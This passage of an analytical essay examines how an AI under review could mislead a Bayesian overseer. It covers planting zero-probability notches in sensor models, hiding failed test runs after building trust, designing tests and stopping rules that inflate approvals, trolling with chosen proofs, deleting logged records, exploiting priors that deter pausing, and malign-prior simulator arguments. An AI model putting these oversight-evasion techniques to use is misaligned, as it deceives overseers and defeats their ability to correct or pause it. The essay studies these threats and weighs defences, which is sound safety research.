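The brittleness theorems assume that someone picks the worst model after seeing the data, whereas in ordinary science the analyst writes the model first and the data don't depend on it. Suppose the unsafe hypothesis is correct except that, by an oversight, it gives 417 a probability of zero. A reading of 417 would then rule the hypothesis out, and the chance of getting one in the first 100 readings is about 10%.

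The theorems describe the position of an adversary who can revise the model after the data arrive. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* mentions an "unscrupulous practitioner", who could design a model extremely close to a sound one and still get an answer as far as possible from the sound model's answer. An AI might have this opportunity if, after an incident, it helps correct the sensor model the overseer will use to judge the incident. Designers can prevent this by committing to a model before the data arrive, though they will sometimes have good reasons to revise it later.

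An adversary that sees the model first and then influences the data can't make notches, so it has to find an existing one, meaning a reading that a hypothesis rules out. Honest engineers leave some, for example when they set a hard limit on a sensor's range or round a tiny probability down to zero. If the unsafe hypothesis rules out 417, an adversary that can produce a reading of 417 can eliminate that hypothesis. The objection that nobody could tailor a model to unknown data doesn't apply here, because the adversary is tailoring the data to a known model. But the adversary needs precise control of the reading, and a value that every important unsafe hypothesis rules out and some safe one allows. The brittleness theorems don't show that a model written in good faith contains such a value.

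The most dangerous adversary can both plant a notch while helping to write the model and produce the matching reading later. A reviewer who can inspect the probability of every reading will find the notch, but one who can only draw samples from the model would need about 10,000 samples to notice that one of the sensor's 1,000 possible values never comes up, or about 17 million if the sensor has a million values.

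One precaution is to mix a little random noise into every hypothesis so that no reading has zero probability. With 1% uniform noise, the notched hypothesis gives 417 a probability of 0.00001, so one such reading multiplies the odds against it by 100 instead of eliminating it. This protects the overseer against a single freak reading, but an adversary that can produce 417 three times still shifts the odds by a factor of a million.

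### Beliefs an agent never tests

An overseer that only forecasts sees what happens next regardless of its prediction, but one that also acts, by choosing tests or pausing an AI, sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. A small set of bad assumptions can therefore lead it to avoid the actions that would show those assumptions are wrong, so that it never corrects them.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, uses a universal prior over all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Its prior depends on the reference machine, the universal computer that fixes program lengths. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that someone who chooses this machine can make AIXI follow almost any fixed rule of behaviour that a program can carry out.

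They start with an ordinary universal mixture and any such rule, and add an environment, here called the trap. As long as the agent follows the rule, the trap behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture predicts. The first time the agent departs from the rule, its reward drops to zero and stays there. Their new prior gives weight 1/2 to the trap and $\varepsilon/2$ to the ordinary mixture, for a small $\varepsilon$. It still gives positive weight to every computable environment, so it counts as a universal prior.

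Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and rewards range from 0 to 1. The agent is then 99% sure of the trap. As long as it follows the rule, the trap and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so its confidence stays at 99%. The expected reward from departing from the rule is at most 0.01, even if the ordinary mixture predicts that departing would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent therefore keeps to the rule whenever it expects a reward above 0.01 from doing so.

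Suppose an overseer is 99% sure that everything will go normally until someone pauses the AI for an inspection, and that the first pause will cause a permanent disaster. Uneventful days don't lower its confidence, because they fit this theory as well as they fit the ordinary view. The overseer never orders a pause, so it never finds out that pausing is harmless. The AI can't install this prior after the designers have fixed the overseer's prior, but it can exploit it by keeping the situation tolerable, because the overseer will consider a pause only when it has almost nothing left to lose.

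A pure predictor with the same prior would soon recover. The rigged mixture assigns any data at least 0.005 times the probability that the ordinary mixture does, so by the log-loss bound its total loss is at most 5.3 nats higher, however long it runs. More generally, changing the reference machine changes the bound on a predictor's errors by only a constant. AIXI also learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but the trap's false predictions all concern actions it avoids, so it never tests them.

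The constant can be large enough to matter even for prediction. Leike and Hutter describe a reference machine on which no program is shorter than some length $m$, which can be as long as the agent's whole life. The machine uses the first $m$ bits of each program to scramble the agent's first $m$ actions. Every course of action has the same expected result when averaged over all possible scrambles, so the agent has no reason to prefer any. The usual error bound for a predictor using such a machine is at least $m$, so it guarantees nothing about the first $m$ predictions.

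The machine behind the trap could pass even if the designers tried to exclude rigged machines by requiring that the chosen machine and a trusted one can each run the other's programs with only a short translation. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, it needs only about seven extra bits to run the trusted machine's programs. For the trusted machine to run its programs, the translation has to describe the rule, and that description is very short if the rule is "never pause the AI". The requirement also assumes that the designers already have a machine they trust. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify a natural machine from how easily machines simulate one another, but the probability distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

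Designers can't use an optimality theorem to choose the prior either. Leike and Hutter show that for any rule a program can follow, some universal prior makes that rule as close to optimal as one likes, even if the rule is to do nothing.

The trap can affect any Bayesian agent whose environment responds to its actions, not just AIXI or programs, if someone can reweight the prior freely. Leike and Hutter give an exception for environments in which no mistake is permanent, where a Bayesian agent that gives enough weight to the distant future eventually does as well as possible. An agent that cares only about its next reward also avoids the trap in simple prediction tasks, because a threat about the future can't deter it. Neither exception suits an overseer whose job is to prevent irreversible harm.

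The remaining remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own calculations recommend. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the best possible from wherever it has ended up, whatever the reference machine. But it may end up in a disaster it can't escape, and it has to take exploratory actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An overseer built this way would sometimes pause the AI, or approve an action, while 99% sure that doing so would be catastrophic, and some of the approved actions would be catastrophic.

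## Can an adversary steer a Bayesian by choosing which true evidence it sees?

An AI with no influence over the overseer's prior may still choose which tests to run, when to stop them and which results to pass on. These choices can mislead the overseer even if everything it learns is true. How badly they mislead it depends largely on whether it knows how the AI chooses.

### A judge who knows the prosecutor's strategy

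*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. By law he must report the full result, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

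Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and incriminates each innocent one with probability 3/7. The probability of an incriminating result is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for a conviction. So the judge convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

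Her updating is perfect. Bayes' rule requires only that the posteriors, weighted by how likely each result $s$ is, average to the prior:

$$\sum_s P(s)\,P(h \mid s) = P(h)$$

Here the average is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that there is no other restriction, so some investigation can produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior. The prosecutor can't change the judge's average belief, but he can choose how it is spread out. He brings her to exactly 50% as often as possible by making her certain of innocence the rest of the time. He loses nothing by this, because she would have acquitted anyway.

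The same constraint limits him. If the judge required 90% certainty, he could get a conviction at most 0.3/0.9, or a third, of the time. Persuasion also doesn't make her verdicts worse than they would be without evidence, since she is right about 70% of defendants, the same as if she had acquitted everyone. But she loses the benefit of an honest investigation.

An AI could do the same with the hospital script if it could design a test with whatever error rates it liked. Under its 5% limit on harm, the overseer approves the script once the probability of a fault falls from 20% to about 10.3%. The AI's best test passes every sound script and 46% of the faulty ones.

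| Test | Scripts approved | Chance that a faulty script passes | Faulty share of approved scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | – | – |
| three runs, all clean | 61% | 12.5% | 4.1% |
| perfect test | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| the AI's best test | 89% | 46% | 10.3% |
| the AI's best test if the harm limit is 1.4% | 81% | 4% | 1.0% |

The designers may have thought of 5% as the most risk they would ever accept, but the AI makes it the risk of every approved script. A possible remedy, shown in the last row, is for the overseer to commit to a stricter limit. The AI then has to design a more accurate test to get anything approved, and the overseer still approves nearly all the sound scripts. This works only if such a test is possible.

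*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) puts a misaligned AI in the prosecutor's place. A human answers $n$ yes-or-no questions and wants to get as many right as possible. The AI knows the answers and wants the human to say "yes" as often as possible. If the human would get $R_0$ right on average from the prior alone, then when the AI uses its own best strategy, the human gets at most $(n + R_0)/2$ right on average, so the AI removes at most half of the expected errors. For example, someone who would average six out of ten without help averages at most eight with the AI.

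The proof relies on the fact that the AI could always show the human two complete answer sheets in random order, the true one and a decoy drawn from the prior. Each is equally likely to be the true one, so the human is willing to say "yes" to any question marked "yes" on either sheet. The AI's best strategy must produce at least as many yeses on average, and the more yeses it produces, the fewer questions the human can get right. If the answers are independent under the prior, the human gains nothing, because the AI can use the prosecutor's trick on each question separately. Correlations between the answers help the human somewhat, and Yachbes and Tardos give a six-question example in which the gain is 26%.

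### Can an experimenter guarantee the conclusion?

An AI that can't design the test may still decide when it ends. In 1996 the statisticians Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld studied when choosing the stopping point lets someone lead a Bayesian to a foregone conclusion. In such a case, the Bayesian is certain beforehand that the experiment will raise its probability for a hypothesis from below some level to above it.

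With an ordinary prior, no stopping rule can guarantee that a hypothesis that starts below 95% will end up at 95% or more. The prior equals the average posterior, so if the posterior were certain to end up at 95% or more, the prior would have to be at least 95% too. By Ville's inequality, a hypothesis that starts at 20% has at most a 0.20/0.95, or 21%, chance of ever reaching 95%, whatever the stopping rule.

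This argument depends on countable additivity, an addition rule that the "modest" priors proposed in answer to Belot do not satisfy. An experiment that may stop after any number of runs has infinitely many possible results, and without the rule the posteriors need not average to the prior.

Suppose a machine displays a positive whole number $n$. Under hypothesis A, $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$. Under hypothesis B, all positive whole numbers are equally likely. Hypothesis B requires a distribution that is finitely but not countably additive, which gives each number probability zero and the whole set probability one. The Bayesian starts with even odds on A and B. Whatever number appears has positive probability under A and zero probability under B, so the Bayesian becomes certain of A, and it could have predicted this before looking. *Avoiding foregone conclusions* (Goldstein, 2001) analyses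 a paradox of the same kind. Improper priors, which spread their weight evenly over an infinite range, can cause similar problems.

Even with countable additivity, the protection holds only on average over the overseer's prior. Suppose an overseer has to judge whether a software change speeds a service up or slows it down. Its prior for the effect is normal and centred on zero, the measurement noise is also normal, and it approves the change once it is 95% sure that the change helps. An AI that stops measuring at the best moment for getting approval succeeds with at most one in 19 harmful changes, averaged according to the prior. But if the effect is exactly zero, an AI that keeps measuring is certain to get approval eventually. If the change does a small enough amount of harm, the chance of approval is still close to 100%.

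The overseer considers such tiny effects unlikely, so they barely affect the average. But an AI that can choose its changes could submit only ones with tiny effects. Each approval might take a very long time and do little damage, so the attack matters mainly if many small harms add up.

### Proofs in a misleading order

A reasoner with unlimited computing time would already know every provable fact. A real overseer must be unsure of some, such as whether a program can ever reach a forbidden state, and an AI could offer it proofs as evidence. Abram Demski shows in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that someone who chooses which theorems to prove to a Bayesian can raise and lower its belief in an unsettled statement as often as they like.

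Let $X$ be the statement. The adversary looks for a theorem $Y$ that the Bayesian doesn't yet know is a theorem, and to which it gives a probability of at most 50% conditional on $X$. The adversary then proves "$X$ implies $Y$", which must be a theorem because $Y$ is. This rules out the case where $X$ is true and $Y$ is false, which accounted for at least half of the probability of $X$. It rules out no case where $X$ is false, so the odds of $X$ fall by at least half. If $X$ started at 50%, one such theorem reduces it to 33% or less, and ten reduce it to below 0.1%. To raise the probability again, the adversary proves theorems of the form "not-$X$ implies $Y$".

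A suitable $Y$ always exists, because no program that always halts can output "yes" for every provable statement and "no" for every refutable one. If the Bayesian, supposing $X$, gave every theorem a probability above 50%, it would give every refutable statement a probability below 50%, so a program that computed its probabilities could be used to separate the two. An adversary with a copy of that program can find $Y$ by checking theorems one after another, but the proof doesn't limit how long the search might take.

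Demski mentions a real case that resembles a single step of this. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption in set theory, implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski paradox). Someone who learns this may reasonably become less confident in the axiom.

Updating on the fact that a statement is provable, rather than on the statement itself, doesn't help the Bayesian much. Demski shows that an adversary can still make the Bayesian's beliefs about some undecidable statements swing forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. The adversary can also make it badly wrong about questions that a later proof would settle. This is a problem for an overseer, which may have to rule before that proof arrives, even if its beliefs about undecidable statements might not matter. Demski was more worried that a reasoner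 might mislead itself in this way by its own choice of which proofs to look at next.

Someone suggested to Demski that the fault lies in updating on information without considering its source. If a person shows you balls from a pit, what you should conclude about the colours in the pit depends on whether they pick the balls at random. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior by Sam Eisenstat that uses a similar idea to resist the attack. Under this prior, nature announces an endless sequence of statements. It draws each one at random from a fixed distribution that gives every statement a nonzero probability, and discards any that contradicts the earlier ones by the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". When the Bayesian sees a proof of $Y$, it updates on $Y$ being the next statement announced, not only on $Y$ being true.

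Until the announcements settle $X$, nature could announce $X$ next. So if $X$ has a 0.1% chance of being drawn each time, its probability can't fall below 0.1%, however many implications the adversary proves. The same reasoning about not-$X$ gives an upper bound. Eisenstat also proved that the beliefs converge, and that their limit depends only on which statements the Bayesian eventually sees, not on their order.

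This protection has drawbacks. A long statement has a tiny chance of coming up in any one draw, so the limits on its probability may be so close to 0 and 1 that they hardly restrict an adversary in the short run. The convergence theorem doesn't establish how long convergence takes. The prior also assumes that nature eventually settles every statement, which is false if the Bayesian sees only proofs, and it includes only the simplest logical connections until someone announces the others. A program can compute the probabilities to any accuracy, but only by enumerating possible sequences of announcements, which is far too slow for practical use. A comment on *an untrollable mathematician illustrated* still calls logical induction, which is also untrollable but not exactly Bayesian, the "gold standard" for uncertainty about mathematics.

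### Deleting and copying records

In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) test how far an attacker can draw a Bayesian's posterior towards a chosen target by deleting or duplicating a limited number of real observations in ordinary data. The attacker knows the data and the statistical model. The Bayesian is "oblivious", meaning that it doesn't consider the possibility of an adversary.

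One case is a trial of microcredit among 16,560 businesses in Mexico. The full data gave an estimated effect on profit of −4.71, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds 95% of the posterior probability) that only just included zero, so it did not support expanding the programme. After the attacker altered 20 observations, or 0.12% of the data, the estimate was +6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43, so a policymaker would probably have concluded that microcredit raises profits.

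The attack can also change one conclusion while barely affecting another. In an analysis of Boston house prices, altering about 7% of the records cut the estimated effect of an extra room from 3.2 to 0.8 but hardly changed the estimated effect of a house's age. An overseer that checked its other conclusions for signs of tampering might find nothing wrong.

Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, study attacks that target a decision instead of a whole posterior. In their example, a regulator uses radon measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota to decide whether a new home in Lake County needs remedial work. The work costs 2,000, and the expected health cost of doing nothing is 2,188 under the full data, so the regulator orders the work. Deleting seven homes from the data, all in other counties, reduces the expected health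 cost to 1,976 and reverses the decision. The deletions affect Lake County because the model uses data from every county to estimate radon levels in each one.

These decisions were already close. Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County partly because its margin was small, and the microcredit data had never clearly shown an effect in either direction. A stronger finding was harder to remove. In a survey of 152 soil samples along the river Meuse, the attacker had to delete 20, or 13%, to reduce the estimated link between frequent flooding and zinc from 0.42 to 0.05. Carreau and colleagues also found that noisy data are easier to manipulate, because a few outlying observations can have a lot of influence. So a large dataset offers little protection if the decision is close and the data are noisy.

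Keeping the prior secret may not help much either. In the housing case, attacks under two different priors altered similar records, so Carreau and colleagues suggest that, with ample data, an attacker may need to know only the likelihood. They reject removing duplicates as a defence because real datasets contain genuine duplicates and an attacker can succeed by deleting records alone. An AI that decides which of its actions to log would have the access to do this.

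### What the overseer assumes about the selection

The seven missing homes mislead the regulator because its model treats the remaining 912 as if nobody had chosen them. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, explain the error with an old puzzle. Two of three prisoners, A, B and C, will die, and A doesn't know which two. He asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die. If the jailer says "B", then A may reason that either he or C survives, so his own chance of dying has fallen from two-thirds to one-half. But A would reason the same way if the jailer said "C", so any truthful answer is certain to lower his estimate.

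The averaging rule doesn't prevent this, because A updates on the fact that B will die instead of on what he learned, which is that the jailer named B. If A survives, the jailer could have named either B or C, but if C survives, he had to name B. Suppose the jailer tosses a fair coin when he has a choice. He is then twice as likely to name B if C survives as if A does, so A's chance of dying is still two-thirds.

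A Bayesian may ignore how its evidence was selected only if the report it received was equally likely in every situation that the report leaves possible, a condition statisticians call "coarsening at random". No jailer can meet this condition. He must always say "B" when C survives and "C" when B survives, so the condition would require him to name both whenever A survives. Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition holds rather rarely.

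If an AI reports every test run and decides when to stop based only on the results, a Bayesian overseer can ignore the stopping rule. Given those results, the decision to stop is equally likely whether the AI's script is faulty or sound, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule. But if the AI already knows the script is faulty, that knowledge might change when it stops, and the timing would then be evidence too.

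By contrast, the AI that hides results and reports only its three clean runs can produce that report for any script. An overseer that knows the AI is hiding results therefore learns nothing from the report and vetoes the script, while one that takes the report at face value approves it. If a tamper-proof counter shows that there were six runs, the first overseer can infer that the three missing runs produced warnings, which raises its probability that the script is faulty to 84%.

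Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a similar opponent, a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer must tell the truth but can leave things out, and a buyer who knows this can discount the sales pitch. The overseer can do the same without being sure that it faces such an opponent. In the script example, it vetoes after three reported clean runs if it initially thought there was more than about a 28% chance that the AI was hiding the bad ones. But an AI could report everything, including warnings, for months until the overseer's suspicion was well below that level, and then start hiding results.

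The selection is much harder to model when the AI has more than one simple way to select. As Grünwald and Halpern point out, the overseer needs probabilities for everything the source might have said in each situation, and it may not know what the possibilities were until the message arrives. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes update rules for cases where the selection mechanism is unknown. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) instead models the attacker as a random process that alters the data, which allows for uncertainty about the attacker's strategy. The likelihood of each observation then becomes an integral with no exact formula, so training takes more computation. According to Naveiro and colleagues, such defences so far deal with attackers who alter the inputs to a trained model, and nobody has yet extended them to attackers who delete or copy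 training data.

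## Can the adversary be one of the hypotheses in the prior?

An AI that hides test results needs some control over what the overseer sees. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that an adversary would not need this control if the overseer's prior gives weight to a hypothesis that describes the adversary.

### Christiano's argument

Suppose an overseer uses the universal prior, which gives each program a weight of 2^(−n), where n is the program's length in bits. The overseer has a long record from a camera and has to predict what the camera will show if it approves some action. Christiano's argument has four steps.

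1. Very short programs can describe whole universes, and intelligent life will evolve in some of them. Christiano guesses that a Turing machine, a simple idealized computer, needs only two to four internal states to produce a universe that is rich enough.
2. Some of the inhabitants will discover that their physics is simple. They can then work out that events in their universe affect what anyone who uses the universal prior will predict.
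3. Some of them will want to use this influence. They simulate other universes, look for someone who is about to base an important decision on the universal prior, and copy that person's data to a place in their own universe that a short program could read from.
4. The program "simulate this universe and read from that place" therefore predicts the person's data correctly. When the important decision comes, the inhabitants write whatever will lead to the decision they want.

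Such a program is a malign hypothesis. It predicts well because an agent inside it makes the predictions, and that agent may later predict wrongly on purpose. The inhabitants do not have to exist anywhere to affect the overseer's forecast, because the forecast depends on what every program would output, and some programs would output whatever such inhabitants chose to write.

Mark Xu argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) that a program that predicts correctly for a while and then lies doesn't need any extra length to encode the switch. The program contains only the laws and starting state of a universe, and the inhabitants of that universe later decide to lie.

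### What ten bits are worth

Call the program that simulates our own universe and reads from the camera the direct hypothesis. If the two programs have lengths $\ell_{\text{direct}}$ and $\ell_{\text{malign}}$, the odds between them after data $D$ are

$$\frac{P(\text{malign} \mid D)}{P(\text{direct} \mid D)} = 2^{\,\ell_{\text{direct}} - \ell_{\text{malign}}} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{malign})}{P(D \mid \text{direct})}$$

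If the malign program is 10 bits shorter, the first factor is $2^{10}$, or 1,024. As long as both programs predict the camera perfectly, the second factor is 1, so the odds stay at 1,024 to one after any number of frames.

Suppose the overseer vetoes any action with more than a 5% chance of harm, and an AI proposes an action that is certain to cause harm. The direct hypothesis predicts the harm, and the malign one predicts no harm. The overseer approves the action if the malign hypothesis has at least 95% of the probability, which means odds of at least 19 to one, or an advantage of about 4.25 bits. Getting a harmless action vetoed is easier, because a little over 5% of the probability is enough, so the malign hypothesis can be up to about 4.25 bits longer than the direct one.

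### Why would the detour be shorter?

The malign program has to describe the simulators' universe and, through them, ours, but this detour can take fewer bits than describing our universe directly. Xu illustrates how with an invented version of Python in which every letter outside quotation marks must be typed ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to type Python's "exec" command, which takes forty letters, followed by an ordinary Python program in quotation marks.

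For the camera, the malign program would save bits by specifying less about where the data are. The direct program can't just describe the camera and its surroundings, because the Earth alone has about $10^{51}$ electrons and listing their positions would take far more bits than the camera will ever record. It is shorter to simulate the whole universe from its simple beginning, but the program must then specify one camera among all the places and times it could read from. The simulators care only about data that someone feeds into a universal prior before an important decision, which leaves fewer candidates. They work out this restriction themselves, so the malign program needs no extra bits to encode it.

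Xu suggests that a simulated universe with intelligent life, along with a rule for reading data from it, might take 16 bytes (128 bits). The other numbers in this example are invented.

| Part of the description | Direct | Malign |
|---|---|---|
| our universe | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| the simulators' universe and where to read from it | – | 128 bits |
| a one-in-1,000 chance that they would bother | – | 10 bits |
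| which camera | 200 bits | 52 bits |
| total | 600 bits | 590 bits |

The malign hypothesis is 10 bits shorter than the direct one. If picking out the camera directly took 180 bits instead of 200, the malign hypothesis would be 10 bits longer, and the odds in its favour would be about a million times lower. Nobody can estimate these lengths that precisely. Xu's range for the simulators' universe is 80 to 8,000 bits (10 to 1,000 bytes).

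Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) quotes a different version of the comparison, by Wei Dai. Suppose the simulators' universe has the same laws as ours but a different starting state, and the simulators build full-scale replicas of our planet. A program that locates our planet and one that locates a replica each need the laws, a starting state and a pointer to one planet, so they should be about equally long. The second program doesn't need to describe the simulators, because they evolve. If the simulators build a trillion replicas, and each has about as much weight as the original, the replicas together outweigh it by about a trillion to one.

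The pointer is the doubtful part, because singling out one replica among a trillion can take 40 more bits than singling out the only one, which would cancel the advantage of having more replicas. Wyeth is sure that a trillion simulations don't have a trillion times the weight of one.

A direct program could also take the same shortcut, by searching our universe for someone who is using the universal prior. In the example, it would then need 452 bits plus whatever it takes to define "someone who is using the universal prior", so it is shorter than the malign program if the definition takes fewer than 138 bits. Christiano thinks the definition would usually be much longer than the description of a simple universe with life in it. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like?* argues that the direct definition would probably take fewer bits, because many conditions must hold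 before a civilization would behave as the argument requires. The argument may depend on this comparison, and no one has worked it out for any actual reference machine.

Charlie Steiner set out to show that the universal prior is not malign, but changed his mind after doing a calculation like the one in the table. He found that whether the prior is malign depends on how many others use it. The simulators would save nothing if every similar observer in our universe used it, because their list of candidates would be as long as the direct program's, but they would save an enormous amount if only one person ever did. So the first overseer to use the universal prior for a momentous decision would be the easiest to manipulate.

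The simulators can also choose which universes to target based on their reference machines. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes would use a machine that makes the simulators' own universe look especially simple. Targeting only these universes gains the simulators another 20 to 30 bits, and concentrating on the one decision in a thousand that matters gains them 10 more.

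### Could the simulators do it?

The simulators can't see which part of their universe the program reads from. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like?* considers a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which may write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That makes $3^{80}$ possible sets of instructions, or about $10^{38}$, and all of them fit everything the simulators could observe. However clever they are, they can only guess what the program reads, and a conspicuous beacon is no more likely than anything else.

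Christiano replies that the direct hypothesis has the same problem. It also needs a very strange rule, one that reads the magnetized spots on one hard drive on a moving planet, and whoever built the camera wasn't trying to make its data easy to find. The simulators are trying to make their output easy to find, and they can put it in many places at once, such as the highest-energy events in their universe or clumps of matter the size of stars. They only need to match a larger share of the possible rules than the camera does by accident. They don't have to be very committed either, since even a 1% probability that they make the attempt lowers the malign hypothesis's prior weight by only about seven bits.

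This seems a good answer to the claim that the simulators have no advantage at all. It doesn't show how large the advantage is, and the critic's other complaint still has some force. Each improbable step reduces the advantage by only a few bits, but together the steps could eliminate an advantage of a few dozen bits.

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). The simulators live in a universe that a program can compute, and no program can compute the universal prior, so they can't simulate anyone who really uses it. They can influence the universal prior, but they can't predict how anyone will use it. At best they can simulate people who use some practical substitute, and predict how those people will use it. But a practical substitute would favour fast programs, because slow ones take too long to run.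 The program that computes the simulators' own universe is slow, so they would have hardly any influence over the substitute.

Timing is also a problem for the simulators. To simulate a victim whose prior includes them, they have to simulate themselves, and this inner simulation runs more slowly than they do. By the time their simulation reaches the moment when the victim reads their message, that moment may be far in their own past.

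Several people replied to nostalgebraist that the simulators need only a rough understanding of their victim. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can work out how to win its trust without simulating the government or the other nine. Chess programs look ahead through many rounds of each player anticipating the other, and they play well even if they assume random moves after the first few. nostalgebraist wasn't convinced that such approximations are harmless here, because small errors could build up from one level of simulation to the next.

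Another reply was to give everyone a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that answers at random where a definite answer would create a paradox. But if the simulators' message depends on the oracle and the oracle's answer depends on the message, the message may be random noise. Someone objected that the message would be pure noise only in the worst case. If there are $2^{100}$ possible messages and only two are consistent with the oracle's answers, the simulators have still conveyed 99 bits. No one in the exchange had a formal model that would settle the question.

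Steiner offers a solution to part of the problem. The simulators run the victim's universe up to the moment when the overseer consults the universal prior. Since they can't compute the answer, they follow every possible answer as a separate case. This adds one bit of description for each bit of the answer, but the direct hypothesis needs the same extra bits, so neither hypothesis gains an advantage. He still concludes that the problem is mostly a curiosity, because nobody has a device that evaluates the universal prior. Approximations that can run only short computations leave out the simulators, and working out what the simulators would want is hard without running them.

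Steiner's reassurance doesn't apply to an overseer that exists only as a definition. In Christiano's 2012 definition of an AI's goal, for example, the simplest program that matches the record of a person could be malign. The AI's goal would then be whatever the simulators write, and an AI that is good at reasoning about its goal may notice this.

### Why Wyeth changed his mind

Wyeth used to reject the argument because he thought that a predictor with the universal prior reasons correctly. He held that if such a predictor concludes that it is probably in a simulation, we should probably conclude the same, and no attack has occurred.

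He changed his mind "somewhat" after conversations at a conference, especially with Sam Eisenstat, whose untrollable prior resists misleading proofs. We know that whatever is making predictions about our universe is a physical thing inside it, such as a brain or a computer, but the universal prior doesn't include this knowledge. Under that prior, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so their coming from a robot's camera is a remarkable coincidence. A hypothesis that explains the coincidence gains probability, and the hypothesis of simulators who are interested only in decision-makers does explain it. We wouldn't give that hypothesis the extra probability, because we never thought the coincidence remarkable.

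Wyeth compares this to the argument that you are more likely to be a thinking being than a rock if a thinking being created the world, so you had better do what the creator wants. He now believes the universal prior gives this kind of argument more weight than a sensible person would.

Wyeth still doubts that the attack would succeed. The simulators' universe has to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve in it fairly soon, because pointing to a very late time may take many bits. The inhabitants must care a great deal about universes they can never visit and have plenty of spare computing power. They may also have to reach agreements with simulators in other universes, whom they can't easily predict. Our own universe must be computable, and preferably simple, or they would have to search through far more simulations to find us. The overseer must also be able to work out what the simulators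 would do. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

His April 2025 post is the newest entry in *Malign Prior Arguments*, LessWrong's index of the debate, which an editor last updated in February 2026.

### Is the universal prior to blame?

David Matolcsi thinks the universal prior is a distraction. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), he imagines an honest, superintelligent Oracle that predicts what people will observe. Humanity is in a dispute with an alien civilization and can either fight or give in. For each option, it asks the Oracle whether the President will approve, ten years from now, of how things went. By any ordinary calculation, humanity would win the war and the aliens' demands are outrageous.

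But the Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle at a moment like this takes few resources, so there are probably many more simulated Oracles than real ones. Someone might run such simulations to influence real Oracles that reason in this way. The Oracle works out that the aliens' values are more common among possible simulators than human values are. It therefore advises surrender, because if it is in a simulation, it will probably see a contented President after a surrender and an angry one after a war.

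Matolcsi mostly blames the question, which was about probabilities when the people who asked it cared about consequences. Suppose the Oracle is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation. In the real world, the President would approve of war with 90% probability and of surrender with 10%. In the simulations, the President always approves of surrender and never of war. The overall probability of approval is then 99.9% for surrender and 0.09% for war. Suppose also that the decision matters a million times more in the real world than in a simulation, which ends soon afterwards. Weighted by importance, war scores 0.001 × 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900, and surrender scores only about 101.

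An overseer that vetoes every action with more than a 5% chance of harm makes the same mistake as the people who questioned the Oracle. It could instead weight the harm under each hypothesis by how much is at stake if that hypothesis is true, but then it has to know what is valuable. If it learns this by observing people, as many proposals suggest, the simulators can show it fake people with different values.

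Matolcsi argues that nearly all simulators would like us to hand power to an AI that works out what they value and then serves them. He is replying to readers who thought the overseer couldn't know what the simulators want, since they might want anything and opposite wishes would cancel out. If he is right, an AI under review could benefit from the simulators without any contact with them, just by proposing itself as the AI that would serve them.

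Vanessa Kosoy also thinks that the universal prior is not at fault. By her account, the attack needs three things: a preference for simple explanations, enough intelligence to work out what kinds of simulators simple universes tend to contain, and hypotheses about the reasoner's own observations. Any capable reasoner prefers simple explanations, and it would be reckless to rely on an AI being too stupid to think about simulators, so the problem lies in the third. A hypothesis about "what I will see" needs a bridge rule, which specifies where in the world "I" am, and a hypothesis that places "me" in a simulation saves bits on this rule.

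She illustrates this with a story in which wizards summon a godlike being to save their world. The being easily explains the world's physics, but can't explain why it is the summoned being rather than a milkmaid. Simulators who are interested only in summoned beings would explain this, so the being concludes that it works for them. An equally intelligent milkmaid would have no reason to believe any of this.

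Kosoy argues that a prior that penalizes slow programs is not a reliable defence. The being in the story reasons about what the simulators would do, as we are doing here, without ever running their universe, so it needs very little computing power. This challenges Steiner's claim that practical approximations are safe, and the objection seems right for a predictor capable of abstract reasoning. It is weaker for a simpler approximation that only runs programs and compares their output with the data.

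### A limited number of errors

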